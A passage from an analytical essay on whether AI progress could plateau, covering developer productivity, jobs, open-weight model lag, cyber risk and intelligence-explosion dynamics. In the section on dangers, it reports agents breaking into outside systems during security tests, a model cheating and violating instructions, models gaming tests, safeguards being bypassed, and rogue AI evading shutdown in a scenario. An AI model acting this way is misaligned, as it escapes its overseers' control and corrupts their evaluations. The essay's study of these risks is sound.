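A pull request is still several steps from a product people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

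Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work at each step. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra machine output is a poor replacement for scarce human effort. The effect is easy to see in a simplified version of one step, with equal weight on the machine's contribution and the human's:

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code from the AI-assisted stage, H is the human effort available to deal with it, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weight on human effort would also cap output.

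The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. They may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data fit either explanation. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

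These results support the slow view more than Douglas's, but the human limit may not be permanent. The company with the doubling target partly overcame it by letting machines do more of the reviewing. If the code remains reliable over several years, other firms can do the same with the models they already have, but if hidden faults accumulate, people will have to go back to reading the code.

### A Medium Scenario

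Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A Medium Scenario*, a fictional timeline published in June 2025, to illustrate how far AI could plausibly change work without superintelligence. They expected to be wrong about the details. In the story, developers make models reliable and able to complete long tasks, but find it very hard to make them more intelligent. By spring 2027, the best AI systems can do most office jobs, although about 4% of people are still smarter than them.

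Companies mostly avoid mass firings because of the bad publicity, and stop hiring instead. By autumn 2026 hiring for knowledge work has fallen by more than two-thirds, and by the following summer it has almost ceased. Young people rush into the skilled trades, whose wages are set to collapse when all the trainees graduate. American unemployment passes 10% in January 2028, and the government sends every adult a cheque for $2,000. When unemployment reaches 15% a year later, the government introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month.

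General-purpose humanoid robots arrive at the end of 2028. Within a year the economy is growing by 20% annually and a quarter of the workforce is unemployed. By 2035 only a third of Americans still have even a nominal job, and most people spend their days on social media that AI produces for them. Robots run laboratories around the clock, and medicine advances three times as fast as in the mid-2020s. AI research never speeds up sharply, because the systems aren't capable enough to do it well and more computing power adds little.

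The scenario makes a good case that an AI system doesn't need exceptional intelligence to replace most employees, but a weaker case that existing systems could do so. In the scenario, developers keep improving reliability until 2027 and robots until 2029, and the most extreme economic effects follow the robots. A plateau in late 2026 would prevent these improvements. Employers in the scenario also adopt the new systems remarkably fast, with few of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

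### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, people looking for their first job will suffer first. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement, so this is far from the collapse in *A Medium Scenario*. But the gap is large for a technology that workers still use for so little of their time.

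AI may not be the whole cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. They employ many people in the occupations considered exposed to AI, and firms that are cutting back usually stop recruiting beginners first. Employers may also be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do next. In that case, a plateau could bring some of the jobs back once managers accepted that the next model wasn't going to do the work.

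AI could also reduce demand for beginners without taking over their jobs. When AI makes code quick to produce but careful review remains scarce, a firm has more reason to hire people with the experience to review it. Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give only limited support for this. Using AI raised output by 27% among ordinary developers and 42% among senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and beginners were still more productive with AI than without it.

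### What would decide between the two views

A real plateau would let researchers separate the gains due to new models from those due to other causes, which the developer studies could not do. With the same models in use year after year, any further rise in output would have to come from experience, specialised training, better tools, lower prices or reorganisation. If the gains kept growing in the second and third years, existing systems could still raise output a lot. If they levelled off within months, most of the earlier growth probably came from new models.

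A second test would be whether anyone could automate a large occupation completely by training a fixed model for it. Doing Patel's taxes would be a good trial. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He did not expect AI that learns on the job as easily as a person until 2032. A specialised system passing the tax test while general ability stood still would be strong evidence for Douglas's view. The slow view would gain support if such systems kept working in demonstrations but needed a person beside them in every real office.

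Software development already gives some reason to doubt Douglas and Bricken's five-year forecast. It has had plentiful training data, results that a program can check, and customers eager to pay, yet developers on GitHub produced only 30% more releases. Accountants and insurance clerks have left far less usable data. Their occupations could change faster than programming has only if missing data were the main obstacle and the people who check, approve and use the work mattered much less than they do in software.

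## The view that serious dangers would remain

The obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and offices hinder criminals much less. A ransomware gang can try a new model the week it comes out because it doesn't have to consult lawyers or reorganise a profession. Many people who study AI risk therefore think a plateau would remove some dangers and leave others in place. They also expect some of the remaining dangers to spread, because models that anyone can download would eventually catch up with the best. The UK government's 2026 scenarios likewise list cyberattacks, scientific research that could be used for weapons as well as medicine, AI systems outside human control, and dependence on AI as risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability.

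### Which dangers need which level of AI

AI takeover depends on further progress more than any other danger does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe it as the risk that a sufficiently advanced AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and can overpower humanity. In the UK government's "Take-Off" scenario, the AIs that pose this risk outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, hide goals they picked up by accident during training, and already have significant control over critical systems. AGI might be enough for a takeover if it ran as millions of fast copies and people had put it in charge of power grids and banks. But systems that struggle with long, open-ended projects seem very unlikely to take over permanently, so a plateau at the 2026 level would remove most of this risk.

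Smaller losses of control have already happened. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems while taking security tests. METR investigated the OpenAI case, in which hundreds of agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the model violated instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). None of these systems appears to have been trying to seize power, but an agent can do damage just by pursuing an ordinary task without regard to its limits, and companies would go on using such agents throughout a plateau.

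Whether a plateau would stop a small group from seizing political power depends on how they would do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls superintelligence could outmatch every rival at once. Nobody would have such an advantage on a plateau. Officials and police can bring down a government by refusing to obey it, and a ruler who wanted to replace them would need something close to AGI and capable robots. Surveillance requires much less capable AI. A government that already collects its citizens' messages can use the models of 2026 to read and sort them, which once required an enormous staff. Open-weight models would extend that ability to governments that no developer would willingly supply.

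The level of AI needed for serious help with biological or chemical weapons is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such a result is weaker than evidence that the models are dangerous. A randomised trial with 153 novices, using models from mid-2025, found no significant difference on its main measure between those with AI help and those without. However, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the models are now well over a year old. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

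On this evidence, the systems of 2026 are more useful to people who already have training and a laboratory than to beginners. A skilled group would therefore not need further progress in AI to carry out an attack. Large numbers of untrained people might need more capable AI to become a threat, though it might not have to be AGI, because it would have to guide them through practical work that goes wrong in ways they can't describe.

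The AI systems of 2026 are already capable enough for cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the owner would not allow, such as reading private files. Anthropic first gave the model only to trusted defenders, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

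Mass persuasion is also possible now. Bengio and colleagues find that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people, and AI can produce it in any quantity and adapt it to each reader. Even in the UK government's mild "Slow Burn" scenario, hostile states use agents to converse with voters before elections. It is less clear how much this would change, because people paid by a researcher to read a message are easier to reach than voters who already ignore most of what campaigns send them. An AI would have to be superintelligent to talk almost anyone into almost anything, if that is possible at all.

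Of these dangers, dependence on AI requires the least capable systems, and a plateau could make it worse by giving habits longer to form. In Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less resilient and less motivated to form real relationships. In another of the UK government's scenarios, where AI is more capable, workers let their skills decay and struggle when the systems fail. Less capable AI could also lead to a shortage of skills. If firms stop training beginners but AI never becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, they will eventually run short of people who can check its work.

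### How open-weight models catch up

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can then copy the weights to a private machine and remove the safeguards with further training.

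Access controls on the best closed models therefore mainly buy time. Suppose open-weight models always reach the frontier's level after a lag of L months:

open-weight level at time t = frontier level at time t − L

While the frontier is rising, defenders with access to closed models keep a lead of L months over attackers who have only open ones. If the frontier stops rising at time T, open models catch up at T + L, and keeping attackers away from closed models no longer achieves much.

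Epoch AI estimates that the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones averaged four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so a statistical tie counts as catching up. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded that score in November 2025, five months earlier.

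AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese models. It set them 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

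| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, ties allowed (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, higher score required (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
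| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than AISI's headline range suggests, since it fell short of a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. The general figure may also be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI can't score closed models that their developers never release.

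If the frontier stopped at the end of 2026, on these figures open-weight models would match it in general ability between the end of April and the end of June 2027, and in cybersecurity between the end of April and the end of July. Models this capable would then become easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, so controls on large data centres would become somewhat less effective.

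Something like this has already happened with Mythos Preview, even though the most advanced models kept improving. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On a test that uses flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in restricted access, but other researchers can download the model and check their results.

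Open models might not catch up completely. In July a joint British and American evaluation, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Moonshot's new Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent closed models. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, might explain the gap. A developer that relies mainly on distillation may have trouble with the hardest tasks, and it can't distill a model it has no access to. GLM-5.3's results a month later make a lasting gap in cybersecurity less likely, but they come from one kind of test.

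If the plateau comes from a technical limit that everyone runs into, the developers behind can keep going until they reach it, but if it comes from a shortage of chips, developers with fewer chips may stall at a lower level. Developers also don't have to publish their weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it or the Chinese government could decide to withhold the next model's. But the controls would fail if even one capable developer published its weights.

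### The "Open Frontier" scenario

In the UK government's "Open Frontier" scenario, AI has the same abilities as in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up. Progress slows after 2028, when international conflict disrupts supply chains and compute runs short. Businesses find cheap open-weight models good enough for most purposes. The leading developers lose market value, which sets off a wider market correction.

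By 2030, American, European and Chinese suppliers compete on price, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. Middle-sized countries depend less on America than before, but many now rely on Chinese infrastructure and standards, and China uses that reliance as leverage. Firms in technology, finance and professional services often give AI considerable access and autonomy.

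Security is much worse than in Slow Burn. AI systems can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and states and criminal groups attack frequently, disrupting critical infrastructure. Malicious actors could also use the scientific abilities of open-weight models to cause serious harm. AI-generated content has set off several international incidents, and Western regulators have little control over the leading Chinese systems.

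In the scenario, operators occasionally lose control of their own AI through misalignment, sabotage or a failure that spreads from one agent to another. Some of these rogue systems have coordinated vast numbers of copies, accumulated resources and evaded shutdown. This is the least convincing part of the scenario, because a system that still needs occasional human help and does badly at open-ended tasks would find it hard to stay ahead of the people hunting it. The scenario also includes shorter outbreaks that cause service outages, and these are easier to believe.

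Attack outpaces defence in Open Frontier but not in Slow Burn, although AI is equally capable in both. The government does not fully explain why, but two differences probably account for most of it. Attackers in Open Frontier have strong models that nobody monitors and whose safeguards they can easily remove. Companies have also given their AI systems more access, so an attacker who hijacks one can do more with it. Cuts in investment can't be the reason, because they hold back safety research in both futures.

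Attackers also gain from the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which security researchers call the patch gap. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and target people who still have the old version. This used to take scarce expertise, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, the model turned them into 8 working exploits. The Decoder reports that the first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired browser shipped.

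An open-weight model can now do this too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six recent Firefox releases in the same way. It succeeded with all six, for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim merely loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. Defenders can run the same model at the same price, but that doesn't help a user who hasn't received the update.

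### Whether a plateau would be a reprieve

The opposing view is that a plateau would be the safest outcome available, because it would give people time to deal with a technology that had stopped changing. Part of the argument comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write about the opposite case, an intelligence explosion. They fear it largely because it would force decisions on people faster than institutions can make them. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. On a plateau, governments could deliberate and learn from mistakes at roughly their normal pace, and many of the new weapons that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from accelerated research would arrive later or not at all.

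Safety researchers would benefit from the extra time. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If models stopped improving, testers could study the same models for years and close loopholes faster than new ones appeared. Open weights would help, since more people could look inside the models. But the UK government expects investment cuts to constrain safety research in both of its slow-progress scenarios, so researchers might have more years to work but fewer colleagues and less compute. Public funding could make up the difference, since safety research costs far less than training frontier models.

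Legislatures usually take years to regulate a technology, but the measured lags before open-weight models match the frontier are only a few months. A law passed after that could punish misuse or forbid new releases, but it couldn't recall copies already on private machines. Governments would do better to regulate things that are harder to copy than software. For example, they could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, or make manufacturers responsible for keeping medical devices secure.

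Defenders have made the most progress in cybersecurity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", whereas making attacks very expensive had previously seemed the most they could realistically achieve.

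A plateau strengthens this claim. Suppose a program contains 400 flaws that a given model can find, and each full scan finds half of those that remain. After nine scans, fewer than one would be left. Real scans would miss some of the same flaws each time, so the number would fall more slowly. After enough scans, though, an attacker with the same model would have almost nothing to discover. If models keep improving, each new one can find flaws that the last one missed, and the defenders have to start again.

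The calculation assumes that the model's abilities are fixed, which would be only partly true on a plateau. Attackers would keep building better tools around the model, and cheaper computing would let them make more attempts. New code would also bring new flaws, though a careful company could scan it before release. More seriously, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

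The number of repairs is becoming a burden. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The rise is partly good news, because defenders' use of frontier models probably explains much of it. But somebody has to install every fix, and attackers can use the published descriptions to target systems where the fixes are missing.

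The first year of a plateau could therefore be more dangerous than the years after it, because open-weight models would reach the frontier while many organisations were still working through the backlog. Later, browsers and other software that updates itself could become safer than they are today, but a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates would stay open to attack for as long as the hospital kept it connected. Biological defences would take longer, because vaccines and better ventilation have to reach people and buildings one at a time, and no comparable defences exist against persuasion or dependence. The plateau would also help less if governments treated it as permanent and were then unprepared for a breakthrough.

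## The view that progress would soon pass any ceiling

Many people who expect superintelligence accept that AI progress could pause, but they think the pause would be short. They see no reason for machines to stop improving at roughly human level, and they expect AI systems to help researchers overcome any obstacles. If they are right, a breakthrough would interrupt the decades of gradual adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee.

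### Why human level would be an odd place to stop

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), makes the fullest case against a plateau at human level. It describes four ways in which AI could improve beyond that point. Developers could keep adding compute and data, invent new methods, organise many AI systems into large groups, or let AI do more of the research that produces better AI. An obstacle to one of these need not block the others. A shortage of training data, for example, would not prevent a developer from running more copies of an existing model. Genewein and colleagues argue that progress would stop exactly at human level only if several obstacles proved insurmountable at the same time.

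Their definitions make this conclusion easier to reach. They define AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matched the best specialist in every field would fall between the two. Progress is much more likely to stop somewhere in such a wide range than at one exact point.

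Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI systems could cross that range even if individual systems stopped improving. Each year, the same money buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and better software cuts the computing power needed for a given task to about a third. Together these trends would cut the cost of running a fixed system to a quarter or less each year, so after five years the same money would run about a thousand times as many copies. Every copy would start with everything the original had learned. By comparison, the chip industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain its historical pace of improvement. Training that many people took decades, whereas a developer could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work.

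Genewein and colleagues conclude that large enough groups of human-level systems would probably exceed human capabilities, at least in how much work they could do. That would matter a great deal, because a group might do in a month what takes a research institute years. It is less clear whether such a group would have ideas no person could have. Each added system might also contribute less as the group grew, especially if the members were copies of one model with the same blind spots.

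All of this concerns AI that has already reached human level. The DeepMind researchers expect, with low confidence, that progress will either stall before AGI or carry AI fairly smoothly through human level into a weak form of superintelligence. They consider both outcomes more likely than a stop at human level, but don't say which is more likely. They also report broad agreement among researchers that current methods won't reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release. Their argument doesn't rule out a plateau beginning in late 2026, which would be a stall before AGI.

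### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner about an obstacle that could hold individual AI systems near human level. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit human concepts such as force, gene and inflation. The models may be able to combine these concepts in new ways but unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

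To illustrate this, the researchers imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, test scores are rising rapidly partly because AI is quickly learning what people already know and can check. The rise would slow as AI ran out of human concepts to learn.

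The example of the imaginary model is persuasive about current training methods, but almost every human would also fail the test it sets. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many generations of scientists, each starting from the concepts of the one before. Lerchner's underlying claim, that computation cannot produce new concepts without a being that experiences the world, is far more contentious. Evidence from recent AI successes is hard to interpret. AI systems have found surprising moves in the board game Go and proved new theorems, but Genewein and colleagues count these as exploration within frameworks that people had already defined.

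Even a real barrier might slow AI rather than stop it. Developers could build systems that form concepts from observation and test them by experiment. Progress would then depend on how long experiments take, because chemical reactions and the growth of living organisms can't be sped up much. Large groups of AI systems might also outperform human organisations while using only human concepts.

### How fast self-improvement could go, and what would stop it

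Recursive self-improvement could take AI past human level faster than anything else. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what would make it explosive and what would bring it to an end. Many models of the process use an equation of this form:

growth of A = k × A^r

Here A is AI's capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, every doubling of A takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

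In several recent models, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour available for research. The exponent is then:

r = 1 + λ − β

The symbol λ measures how much the extra labour adds after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Doubling times get shorter only if λ is larger than β, which means the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

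Ord thinks these models make a singularity look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in steps. One AI system helps to build a better one, which then starts work on the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time. It may be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for better pretraining, and decades for a new way of making chips. He proves that A can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

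An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this works. Suppose AI researchers take over the job of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to produce new chips. From the fourth doubling onwards, speed would double every three months, so it would grow 16-fold each year but never become infinite.

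The three-month minimum in this example is a cap on the speed of progress. Under such a cap, AI still passes every level of capability if it has enough time. A cap on capability itself makes the curve flatten out, however fast it was rising before. The simplest equation for this is:

growth of A = kA − kA²/K

The second term is negligible while A is small, but it cancels the first when A reaches K. Only this kind of cap would rule out superintelligence, and only if K were low enough. Slow progress without such a cap might look like a plateau for many years and still lead to superintelligence.

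Ord lists six kinds of ceiling on capability. He doesn't say what would lift each one, so the right-hand column is an inference from his descriptions.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must run experiments and may be unable to predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one star to supply energy | Expansion to other stars |
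| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute | A different method |
| Training data | Nobody has recorded much of the knowledge that certain skills require | New recordings and experiments |
| Earlier limits | Weaknesses in the first AI system stop the process before any other ceiling | A better starting system |

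The first two ceilings are probably far above human level. Any of the others could lie below superintelligence, but people might be able to lift them, which is the main reason to expect a plateau to be temporary.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI took over more of the work. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would continue at a steady but much higher rate, and eventually it would level off. He stresses that even a simple speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

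However, his analysis gives a reason to doubt that efficiency alone would lead to superintelligence. Even with unlimited compute, performance might level off on work whose results a program can't check. AI could then become almost free to run and still be worse than people at some important tasks.

### When one method levels off

Some people who expect large language models to level off before AGI still worry about superintelligence, because they think it will come from a different kind of system. They believe language models may keep getting better at code and mathematics but will always lack something essential, and that ten or twenty years is ample time for researchers to invent and refine a replacement.

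The human brain is good evidence that a better method is possible, because it can learn a job from far less data than a language model needs and runs on about 20 watts. If superintelligence requires such a method, a ban on very large training runs might not delay it much. The ban could even bring it forward by pushing researchers to look for better methods instead of building larger models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list several such changes in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Computers could barely tell a cat from a car until 2012, when the neural network AlexNet far outperformed earlier systems. They could not beat the best Go players until AlphaGo in 2016, or hold much of a conversation until GPT-3 in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that obstacles may remain between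 present AI and superintelligence, but they expect researchers to overcome them. Private investment in AI was more than 20 times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams.

The most recent change came as some people were predicting a plateau. Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Reasoning models still build on pretrained language models, so this is evidence that developers can extend the current approach, but they have yet to show that they can replace it.

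The history of passenger aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues use to illustrate a stall, supports both sides. By the early 1950s propeller airliners were close to their practical speed limit, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet airliners then flew more than 50% faster, but within a few years they reached the next limit, which still holds.

### Why a plateau could leave people unprepared

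Years of slow progress might make people careless before a new method ended the plateau. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) expects politicians to lose interest in regulation during a plateau, while companies press them to remove safeguards so that progress can resume. People who had warned of rapidly growing dangers would seem to have raised a false alarm, and officials would be slower to believe them the next time. Opinion can change quickly, as it did when Narayanan and Kapoor won converts after GPT-5.

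Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper, so a new method could use far more compute from the start. Leicht asks what would have happened if developers had invented today's language models when compute was 100 times cheaper. If hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, compute would become that cheap in about 11 years. It might take longer, because AI companies pay for much of the current progress in chips and would buy fewer if investors lost interest.

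People would also have grown used to relying on AI. When ChatGPT appeared, hardly anyone depended on it, so its faults did little damage. After a decade of adoption, firms could connect a new kind of system to their data and customers almost immediately, before anyone had found its weaknesses. Safety techniques designed for language models might not work on it.

Leicht recommends that governments build up the expertise to monitor AI research instead of relying on narrow rules for existing systems. He also thinks people who warn about AI should openly discuss the possibility of a plateau, so that a slow period doesn't discredit them. Officials could still use a plateau to write lasting standards, but they would need a way to notice when the technology had changed.

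### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

If AI can already speed up AI research, even systems that had stopped improving would help people look for a way past a plateau. The most striking evidence of such a speedup comes from Anthropic, which tracks its models' abilities with an internal index. METR reviewed the company's evidence in late 2026. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR estimated the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Naam, METR also judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, this means that AI's help was adding between 45% and 90% of the old rate of progress.

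Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly, because Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains that the index combines internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Naam also notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and a developer that is behind has the advantage of knowing what is possible.

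According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. The cause matters for a plateau because gains that depend on ever-larger budgets would end when investors stopped increasing them, while gains from AI assistance would continue for as long as researchers used it.

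Evidence about individual researchers' productivity is similarly disputed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at the company could accomplish. He assumed that each line of code was as good and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Another reason for caution is that releases among developers on GitHub rose far less than the amount of code. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

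Asking the researchers hasn't settled the matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the research itself.

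Data on everyday work inside AI companies suggest that such full automation is still distant. Naam reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Such systems can save researchers a lot of time, but people still have to divide the work into small pieces and decide what to try next.

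Even if METR is right about Anthropic, a year of faster progress does not show that an explosion has begun. Ord explains that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. If there is a ceiling, faster progress would not remove it, and AI would reach it sooner.

### How long the next wait could be

The strongest reason to doubt that a plateau would be short is that researchers have sometimes waited decades for a new method. Convolutional neural networks, the design AlexNet used, date from the 1980s, but computers remained poor at recognising images for more than 20 years afterwards. AlphaGo's victory at Go came 19 years after a computer beat the world chess champion. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples also include only obstacles that researchers eventually overcame. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks tend to lose old skills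 when they learn new ones, but they still have no fully satisfactory solution.

Some of these waits might be shorter today. AlexNet succeeded largely because fast graphics chips and a large collection of labelled images had become available, and developers now have far more compute and data. But if AI stopped improving despite that compute, researchers would probably be waiting for an idea, and nobody can predict when one will arrive. Having more researchers helps less than it seems to, because ideas also get harder to find, as they did in the chip industry.

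The main difference from earlier waits is AI itself, since researchers in the 1990s did not have thousands of AI assistants to write code and run experiments. The systems of late 2026 would be most useful if the missing method were a combination of known techniques that people could find by trying many variants and measuring the results. They would help much less if someone first had to see the problem in a new way, because they are worst at that kind of open-ended work.

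## What could bring progress to a halt

AI progress could plateau because of a missing idea, shortages, falling returns or a decision to stop. Most of these causes would slow progress without ending it.

### Chips, electricity and money

The total computing power available for AI has been tripling every year, which is too expensive to continue for long. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, describes in detail the obstacles to further growth, beginning with chips.

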